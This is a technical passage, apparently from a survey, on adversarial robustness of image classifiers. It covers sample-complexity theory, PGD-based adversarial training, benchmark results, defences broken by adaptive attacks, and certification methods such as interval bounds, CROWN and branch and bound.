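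The learner cannot look up the right labels, because Montasser scrambles the class at random and gives the learner access to it only through RERM. More data does not help, because for each sample size m he makes the class so large that many wrong classifiers still fit the whole sample. A learner with another form of access to the class might need fewer runs. For linear classifiers, d* is close to d, so the number of runs required is modest.

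Sometimes a single member of the class can replace the vote. For example, a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, at their median. Hanneke and Shaeiri generalise this with the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the majority on every input where fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner succeeds with a sample size of order k d log k/ε. No such k exists for the class on which proper learners fail.

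### Why robustness can still cost more data

These results mean that an infinite perturbation set adds at most a constant factor to the worst-case sample size. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved a lower bound for Gaussian data that holds for every learning algorithm and seems to contradict this. In its model, the two classes are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √n, and the noise in each of the n dimensions has a standard deviation of order n^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an ordinary error of 1%, but robustness in an l-infinity ball of radius ε takes at least on the order of ε²√n / log n examples.

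The gap arises because random noise in a linear classifier's weights mostly cancels out on random inputs, but an adversary can exploit all of it. Suppose n = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 6, and the learner uses its one example, multiplied by its label, as the weights w. On new inputs, the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier errs on only 0.3% of them. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. At ε = 0.25 the reduction is about 12,100, and the robust error is around 70%.

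Averaging nine examples cuts the noise in the weights to a third. The adversary can then lower the margin by only about 4,500, and the robust error is close to zero. In general, the noise in the weights must fall to about 1/ε per coordinate, which takes on the order of ε²√n examples.

The two theorems are consistent because they cover different sets of distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound covers every distribution, including some that require on the order of 10,000/ε examples to learn a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions, even without an adversary. The Gaussian model is much easier. It requires one example for ordinary learning and on the order of √n for robust learning, which is still far below the worst case. An adversary can therefore greatly increase the data needed for an easy problem, even though the hardest robust problem needs only a constant factor more data than the hardest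 ordinary one.

In the Gaussian model, the lower-bound proof of Schmidt and colleagues uses a single perturbation for each class, which the adversary applies to every input in that class. The need for extra training samples in this model therefore doesn't come from having infinitely many perturbations either.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data and classifier. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every input value is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1 and can learn from one example. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example is also enough in the Gaussian model if the learner has enough unlabelled ones. The learner can find the line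 through the two centres from unlabelled inputs, then use a single label to match each centre to its class.

### What RERM would have to compute

A small sample size is of little use if the learner cannot carry out RERM. Each run must account for every perturbation of every example it keeps. Montasser's result makes robust learning efficient in the realizable case whenever RERM is efficient, but it does not make RERM efficient. For neural networks, finding the worst perturbation and finding the best parameters are both hard, and adversarial training does both only approximately.

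A linear classifier for images of 3,072 numbers has d = 3,073, so the bound 60d/m falls below 10% only with more than 1.8 million examples. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The 60 comes from a proof designed to be short, and the true constant may be much smaller.

Still, the counting proof suggests a practical method of adversarially training several networks on random halves of the data and letting them vote. The proof's main premise is that each classifier is right on all perturbations of the examples it was trained on. Networks can come close to satisfying this, at least when tested with attacks. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted their attack on nearly all CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of the test images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such a vote would narrow this gap or reduce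 robust overfitting, in which further training raises robust error on new data.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the networks fail on different perturbations. Szegedy and co-workers found that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained on different data, which gives reason to doubt that they do. But those networks were not adversarially trained, and networks that are may share fewer mistakes.

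## Training neural networks by searching for harmful perturbations

Every learner in the last section relies on RERM. Adversarial training approximates it for neural networks with gradient searches, repeating this loop many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights θ fixed and search U(x) for a perturbation of each image that raises the training loss.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

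Step 2 approximates the inner maximisation in the formula by Mądry and colleagues, and step 3 is one small step of the outer minimisation. A ten-step search calculates ten gradients before the one used to update the weights, so each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

### Projected gradient ascent

The usual inner search is called PGD, for projected gradient descent, although it climbs. For an l-infinity ball, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, write one step as

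δ ← Π [ δ + η · sign( ∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

The gradient ∇_δ L gives how fast the loss rises with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, η is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted perturbation. The table shows one step for three pixels on the 256-level scale, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
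|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 40 | 254 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Change after the step | +9 | −5 | +2 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | +1 |

The projection reduces the first change to the radius and limits the third so that the pixel value doesn't exceed 255. The perturbed pixels are 108, 35 and 255. Pixel 3 moves as far as pixel 1, although its slope is 20 times smaller, because an l-infinity ball limits each pixel's change separately. An l2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so the search there moves each pixel in proportion to its slope.

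The search can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a harmful perturbation. Suppose a network gives an input z the score 0.5 − |z| and classifies it correctly when the score is positive. For x = 0.3 and a radius of 0.7, the perturbed inputs range from −0.4 to 1, and the network fails on those above 0.5. A search that starts above 0 moves to 1 and finds the failure, but one that starts below 0 stops at −0.4, where the score is still 0.1. A uniformly random start misses the failure with a probability of 29%, and five independent starts all miss it with a probability of 0.2%. In 3,072 dimensions, nobody knows what share of starts would miss a failure, so restarts help, but finding no failure doesn't prove that the network is robust.

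Even a perfect search for the highest training loss can miss a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an input. Suppose there are three labels, and under one perturbation the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each. The network is right, with a cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability) of 1.08. Under another perturbation, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one of the others 0.55, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first perturbation and overlooks the second. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) recasts adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the learner have different objectives.

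### What the weight update needs

Step 3 treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. It concerns a function F(w) = max over z in Z of f(w, z), and the version that Robey and colleagues state has three conditions:

- f is convex in w for every z;
- f is continuous in z for all w near the point of interest;
- Z is compact.

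Then the slopes of F at w are the slopes of f with respect to w at the maximising values of z, together with their weighted averages. If there is a single worst perturbation, one can hold it fixed while differentiating the loss with respect to w, even though the worst perturbation may change as w changes.

If the loss is f(w, z) = wz with z between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is F(w) = |w|. At w = 2, the maximiser is z = 1 and the slope is 1, so a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 lowers both w and the worst-case loss to 1.9. If the search wrongly returns z = −0.5, the computed slope is −0.5, and a step with the same step size raises both to 2.05.

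A network's loss is not convex in its weights, but another version of the theorem instead requires the loss's gradient to vary continuously with the weights and the perturbation. Standard networks meet this condition except at the boundaries between their linear regions. Both versions also require a perturbation that truly maximises the loss, which PGD is not guaranteed to find.

A perturbation that the search misses doesn't affect the update, so training doesn't teach the network to resist it. Robey and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using perturbations found with a single large gradient step. It labelled 98.1% of test images correctly under the same one-step attack but only 13.0% under a ten-step attack. A network trained with the longer search labelled 95.5% correctly under the one-step attack and 93.1% under the ten-step attack.

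### One constraint for every perturbation

Robey and colleagues rewrite the whole problem as a semi-infinite program, like the convex ones discussed earlier but without the convexity that limits how many constraints matter. Each example gets a ceiling t(x, y) on its loss:

minimise E[ t(x, y) ] subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ t(x, y) for almost every x, δ and y

The lowest possible ceiling is the worst loss over the perturbation set. Duality attaches a price to each constraint. With the weights fixed, the problem is linear in t, so the best prices give the same value as the original. An example's prices must add up to its probability under D. Dividing by that probability turns them into a density λ over perturbations, and training becomes

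min over θ of max over λ of E_(x,y) [ E_(δ~λ) [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

The adversary now chooses a distribution of perturbations for each example, so λ is a randomised selection map. The objective is linear in λ even when the loss has many separate peaks in δ, but λ has infinitely many dimensions.

The optimal density has a closed form:

λ*(δ) = max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ) / γ

For each example, γ is a positive constant and μ is the value that makes the density integrate to 1. Perturbations with a loss below μ get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ.

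### Whether a worst density exists

The formula does not quite solve the problem as stated. Suppose the loss is 1 − |δ| for δ between −1 and 1, which peaks at 1 when δ = 0. Lowering γ from 0.25 to 0.01 raises μ from 0.5 to 0.9 and the expected loss from 0.83 to 0.97. Even smaller values of γ bring the expected loss closer to 1, but no density reaches it, because every density assigns zero probability to the single point δ = 0. The "max over λ" should therefore be a supremum, which is attained only if the highest loss covers a region of positive volume.

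The proof by Robey and colleagues assumes that an optimal density exists and uses it to put a finite bound on the integral of λ². The formula is exact for the problem with such a bound. It therefore describes a smoothed adversary, which can come arbitrarily close to the worst case without reaching it.

"Almost every" means that sets of perturbations with zero volume are ignored. This makes no difference if the loss is continuous and the perturbation set is a ball, because every perturbation then has neighbours with nearly the same loss, and these fill some volume. The robust loss, however, jumps between 0 and 1. The classifier on the circle that fails only at 90 degrees has a robust error of 100%, but its expected error is zero under any density of rotations. The equivalence therefore covers the graded loss used in training but not isolated mistakes. Robey and colleagues present their results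 as valid for arbitrary perturbation sets, but for a finite set, such as word substitutions, this is true only if weights on the individual members replace the density.

### Sampling perturbations instead of maximising

Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a training method called DALE. Since nobody knows μ and γ in advance, they set μ to 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss. They then search with

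δ ← Π [ δ + η · sign( ∇_δ log L(θ, x + δ, y) + √(2ηT) · ξ ) ]

where ξ is random noise and T is a temperature. This is a form of Langevin Monte Carlo, which mixes uphill steps with noise so that, in the long run, the points it visits follow a chosen density. At T = 0 it is exactly PGD, since taking the logarithm leaves the sign of every slope unchanged. At a low temperature, the noise mostly reverses the direction of pixels with small slopes.

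Sampling exactly from a density proportional to the loss produces a weak adversary. Suppose the loss is 5 on one perturbation in a million and 0.1 on all the others. The expected loss under this density is 0.1002, barely more than under uniform noise. The method's strength against attacks therefore probably comes more from its steps toward higher loss than from the density it approximates.

DALE also limits the average loss on clean images to a chosen level c. Training multiplies the clean loss by a weight, which rises while the limit is exceeded and falls once it is met. The table shows results from 2021 for a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. TRADES, an alternative method, adds a penalty when predictions on clean and perturbed images differ.

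| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, c = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

DALE gained a few points on both measures. Robey and colleagues credit the automatic weight for the gain, but the fixed weight in the last row scored higher than the automatic one at c = 0.5 in both columns. The attack used for these figures was also fairly weak. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a much larger network from the same year, trained with extra data, kept about 66% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks.

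### Constraints on averages and at every data point

The limit on clean loss applies to an average over the unknown distribution D, but the learner sees only a sample from D. Chamon and Ribeiro showed in 2020 when such constrained problems can be learned. Robey and colleagues adapt this theory to adversarial training. They show that, under three assumptions, a solution of the dual problem on the sample is nearly optimal, and its clean loss on new data exceeds the limit by no more than the sampling error. The assumptions are that the class of networks can closely approximate any average of its members, that some network has a clean loss strictly below the limit, and that the sample averages of both losses are close to their true values for every network at once.

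The last assumption, uniform convergence, is the doubtful one. It fails for the class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. Robey and colleagues point to growing evidence that it holds for real networks, but the gap that Schmidt and co-workers measured between training and test images shows that the two averages can differ greatly.

A limit on an average also allows a very high loss on a few inputs. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, instead require the constraint to hold at every data point, with probability one. They show that uniform convergence is then no longer enough, using a problem with a single number θ:

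minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur

The inputs x lie between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0, so the solution is θ = 0, with a value of 1. A learner with N examples can only set θ to the smallest x in its sample. If the inputs are spread evenly and N is 1,000, the smallest is typically about 0.001 and the value is wrong by 0.002. If small inputs are instead so rare that the probability of drawing one below x is e^(1 − 1/x), the smallest of 1,000 examples is about 0.13 and the value is wrong by 0.24. With a million examples, it is still wrong by 0.13. The error shrinks even more slowly for some other distributions, so no sample size is large enough for all of them. The learner violates the constraint on only about one new input in N, but it underestimates the optimal value when the constraint must hold for every input.

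Boero and colleagues attribute the problem to the multipliers, which are the weights on the constraints. An input's multiplier measures how much the solution depends on its constraint, relative to the input's probability. Here the solution depends entirely on the constraint at x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier is infinite. If no multiplier exceeds γ, uniform convergence is enough again, and the error grows in proportion to γ.

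Clipping the multipliers during training enforces such a cap, which is equivalent to letting the learner violate constraints at a penalty of γ per unit. In the example with evenly spread inputs, a cap of 8 leads to θ = 0.2, which violates the constraint on a fifth of all inputs. A cap of 98 reduces that share to 2%. Clipping thus makes the problem learnable by partly relaxing the requirement that made it hard. If each data point's constraint limits its worst-case loss, the learner faces this difficulty with rare inputs in addition to the search over perturbations.

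### Training against several types of perturbation

PGD needs a particular ball to project onto, but an attacker may choose between, say, l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations. There are three common ways to train against all of them:

- The average scheme runs one search per type and minimises the mean of the resulting losses.
- The maximum scheme runs the same searches but trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss for each image.
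- The multi-step scheme runs a single search. At each step it tries one move for each type and keeps the move that raises the loss most.

The linear classifier with weights (3, −4) gave the input (1, 0) a margin of 3. With radii of 0.3 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 0.7 for l1, the worst perturbations reduce that margin to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The maximum scheme trains on the l1 perturbation here, while the average scheme uses all three. In the average scheme, low losses on some types can offset a high loss on another. Losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 on an image average 0.4, which is lower than the average when all three are 0.5, but an attacker who can choose the type does more damage in the first case. The maximum scheme trains against that attacker directly, but all three schemes depend on how well their searches work.

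A network's accuracy under each type of perturbation does not determine its accuracy under their union, where an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every type. If a network has 70%, 75% and 80% accuracy under three separate attacks, its accuracy under the union can be anywhere from 25%, if it fails on different images each time, to 70%, if its failures under the first attack include all its failures under the other two.

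RobustBench ranks networks separately for l-infinity and l2 perturbations, so its figures do not show how well one network resists both. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework that uses ten networks from the l-infinity list, reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. A high rank on one list is therefore poor evidence that a network resists an attacker who can change the norm.

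### Perturbations absent from training

Natural changes such as fog alter many pixels by much more than 8/255. In *RobustBench*, the project's guide to its models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labels 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three trained against l-infinity perturbations label only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly.

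Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 73.5%, while a large network trained against l-infinity perturbations scores 82.8%. Networks built for such corruptions reach 92.8%. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scores slightly higher, at 39.5% against 36.1% for an l-infinity-trained one. The adversarially trained network is also less accurate on clean images, and both keep a little over half of their clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore helps with some natural changes, but may not help with a given one.

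The design of a network also affects its robustness to perturbations it wasn't trained on. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against l-infinity perturbations and also tested them on l1 and l2 perturbations. Robustness to both unseen types improved when they replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with several convolutional layers.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study matched individual people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices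 85% to 87% of the time.

The four networks' agreement with people had to average about 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two networks can agree with a given person. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore resist small perturbations of ordinary photographs without having its decision boundaries where people would put them.

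### Current robust accuracy

The table gives the highest accuracies under AutoAttack in an l-infinity ball from the RobustBench leaderboard in April and May 2026. It also gives the highest from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose networks are not on the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

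| Dataset and radius | Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 44.04% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the same attacks. The improvement since then has come largely from larger networks and more training data. The leaderboard's first entry is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Smaller networks still do much worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that three versions of a recent defence on a mid-sized network label 84% to 86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly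 when the images are clean, and 48% to 50% under the most damaging attack.

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. The leaderboard omits some of the largest training efforts, such as the one in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), so 59.68% may not be the highest accuracy reached. Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test images. RobustBench lists one ImageNet network at 59.56%, while Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the same network on a different sample of 1,000 images. An accuracy near 60% measured on 1,000 images is typically off by about 1.5 points.

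### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks partway through training and then falls on new images. In ordinary training, large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still improve on new data. The usual remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. One widely copied method sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every pass through the data, and keeps the version of the network that classifies them most accurately under attack.

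The remedy is less necessary with more data. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another, on mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a generative model. They used a 40-step PGD attack for this comparison.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
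| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Longer training helped when Wu and colleagues used generated images. They always tested the last version of the network instead of stopping early, and tripling the number of passes through the data raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. This suggests that robust overfitting results largely from a shortage of varied images. It also fits the lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robustness requires many more examples than ordinary accuracy.

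### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust networks average 87.5%, which is 12.0 points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the two gaps are 17.9 and 8.5 points. The second comparison is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the first also includes the effects of differences in design and data. Across all four benchmarks, only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

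Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that some useful features are fragile. Suppose one feature agrees with the correct label on 90% of inputs and the adversary cannot change it. A second feature is always 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, but the adversary can shift it by 0.02. A classifier that uses the first feature has 90% clean and robust accuracy, while one that uses the second has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adding training data cannot remove this trade-off. A related explanation is that the perturbation sets are too large, so even a perfect classifier has some robust error, as the threshold at 4.25 on the line does.

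Robust networks may instead lose accuracy because they lack data or suitable training. Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation for CIFAR-10, where training on generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 points and accuracy under attack by almost as much. Their largest network is also more accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's ordinary network (94.78%), although the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%.

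They also varied the weight of the TRADES penalty, which is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.2% to 70.7%. Much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems avoidable. The larger gap on ImageNet could have either cause.

### Why strong-looking defences fell

A defence can raise accuracy under attack by making the search harder, without making the network more robust. If a network first rounds its inputs, for example, small changes have no effect until a value crosses a rounding boundary. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays at its starting point. The harmful perturbations remain, and an attacker can find them by searching without gradients.

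RobustBench records several defences that lost accuracy when someone adapted the attack:

- One defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the input can switch signals on or off and make the gradient misleading. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% on CIFAR-10. Thirty runs of a random search that uses no gradients, together with one gradient attack, reduced this to 7.40%.
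- Another adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers computed perturbations on the original network and applied them to the new one.
- A third, MeanSparse, removes small variations in a network's internal signals. Replacing this operation with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients lowered its accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

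Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 network based on the older figure, but it ranks second with the figure from the last correction.

Even without such obstacles, a better search usually finds more errors. Croce and colleagues attack one network on 50 test images, of which it labels 46 correctly. Simple PGD lowers its accuracy from 92% to 58%. A version that adjusts its own step size lowers it to 54%, and adding a second version with a different loss lowers it to 52%.

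Automatic checks can flag some misleading results. One in *Auto-ART* detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide their gradients, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. RobustBench is stricter and accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when labelling an image, and run no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. They make an exception for those with provable guarantees, since a proof also covers attacks nobody has tried.

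## Certifying a network by bounding its outputs over the whole set

A classifier may fail at an untested point in a ball, no matter how many points a tester checks. Ruling this out requires knowledge of the classifier's structure.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier who can submit inputs and read the labels but cannot look inside the classifier. Suppose the certifier knows only that the classifier is linear and takes two input numbers. The l1 ball around an input is then a diamond, and a straight boundary that cuts into it must cut off at least one of its four corners. Querying the input and the four corners therefore gives the exact robust loss at that input. Estimating the robust error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² inputs, with five queries each.

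An l2 ball in the plane is a disc, and a deterministic certifier can't always certify a linear classifier on it through queries alone. However many points of the disc the certifier has checked, a line can cut off a sliver that contains none of them. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, even with queries outside the disc, any deterministic certifier can receive answers consistent with both a boundary that crosses the disc and one that misses it. They leave certifiers that choose queries at random to future work. A certifier that can read the weights can compute the answer directly from the closed form for linear classifiers.

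The disc is easier to certify with tolerance, meaning that either answer is acceptable when the classifier is robust at radius 1 but not at radius 1 + γ. The certifier can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. If every corner has the correct label, so does the whole polygon, including the smaller disc. The polygon needs eight corners at γ = 0.1 and 71 at γ = 0.001.

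Even tolerance does not help with the class of classifiers that assign label 1 to a single point of the plane and label 0 to all others. This class has VC dimension 1, but any finite list of queries can miss the point labeled 1.

### Interval bounds

The owner of a neural network can read its weights, and these are enough to bound its outputs over an infinite set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the steps. If a layer computes z = Wx + b, and each input value lies within r of a centre c, then

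centre of z = Wc + b, radius of z = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. If the whole range is positive, the network labels every member of the ball correctly.

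Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

On the interval [−1, 1], the network output 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1.5 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each ReLU separately between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and fails to prove robustness. This bound is too low because the two ReLUs can't both equal 1 for the same x. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1.

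Splitting the inputs at 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so 0.5 is the exact minimum over the whole interval.

### Finitely many linear pieces

The split works because the network is linear on each half. Every ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many such regions. A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input, and once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear function. N ReLUs have at most 2^N on/off patterns, and for each pattern a linear program finds the lowest margin over the part of an l-infinity ball where that pattern holds. Unlike a cover, these regions leave no gaps and need no extra margin.

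The problem is that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Two ReLUs can compute the function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself doubles the number of pieces, because each piece crosses ½, where the copy peaks, and so splits in two. Twenty copies in a row use 40 ReLUs but produce 2^20 pieces, more than a million. A small ball may cross far fewer pieces, since a ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the ball adds no new activation pattern.

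No method can avoid this growth in every case unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Katz and co-workers (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box makes a ReLU network violate a given condition. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 when it is true. Adding one such term for each clause gives a sum of 0 exactly when all the clauses hold. Further ReLUs can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

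A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four of the competing tools solved all 100 networks in a set that encodes puzzles with 2 to 100 variables.

### Lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. CROWN, a widely used version from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

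αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum, found without a split. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes linear bounds like these layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This gives one linear function that never exceeds the true margin, and its minimum over the ball has the same closed form as a linear classifier's. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to make this minimum as high as possible.

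Linear bounds can still be too loose. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.25. The output is always 0.25, but the bound has to use the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second. Even the best slope for the lower line, α = ½, gives a lower bound of only −0.25.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines such bounds with splitting:

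1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current part of the ball. If it is positive, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the part for an adversarial example. If there is one, stop, because the network is not robust.
3. If the search finds nothing, split the part in two and repeat the steps on each half.

One can split the range of an input or split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, but image classifiers have many, so splitting ReLUs suits them better. In the last example, fixing whether x is positive makes both hidden units linear, and the bound becomes exact. Most of the 2^N on/off patterns never have to be bounded separately, because one bound often covers many of them.

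Mixed-integer programming gives the same problem to a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU that can switch gets an output y and a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off states is found to be impossible, NeuralSAT adds a rule that excludes it from the rest of the search.

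These exact methods are complete, meaning that with unlimited time and exact arithmetic they either prove robustness or find an adversarial example. IBP and CROWN on their own are incomplete, since they may return "unknown" however long they run. A complete method can also return "unknown" if it reaches a time limit. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN settled 1,551 of 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, settled 3,164.

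### Lipschitz certificates

Branch and bound can take minutes for one image. A known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate after a single pass through the network. Suppose that when the input moves by an l2 distance ε, the list of scores moves by at most Lε. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much as the whole list. If y is the top label and j the runner-up, with scores F_y and F_j, the label therefore cannot change as long as

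ε < (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (√2 L)

With scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers. Finding a constant small enough to be useful is hard. The usual bound is the product of the layers' constants. In the example with margin 1.5 − |x|, the margin changes at a rate of at most 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The last layer can stretch them by √2 again, so the product is 2. At x = 0, this gives a certified radius of 0.75 instead of the true 1.5. If each of ten blocks in a network lost a factor of 2 like this, the radius would be about a thousand times too small.

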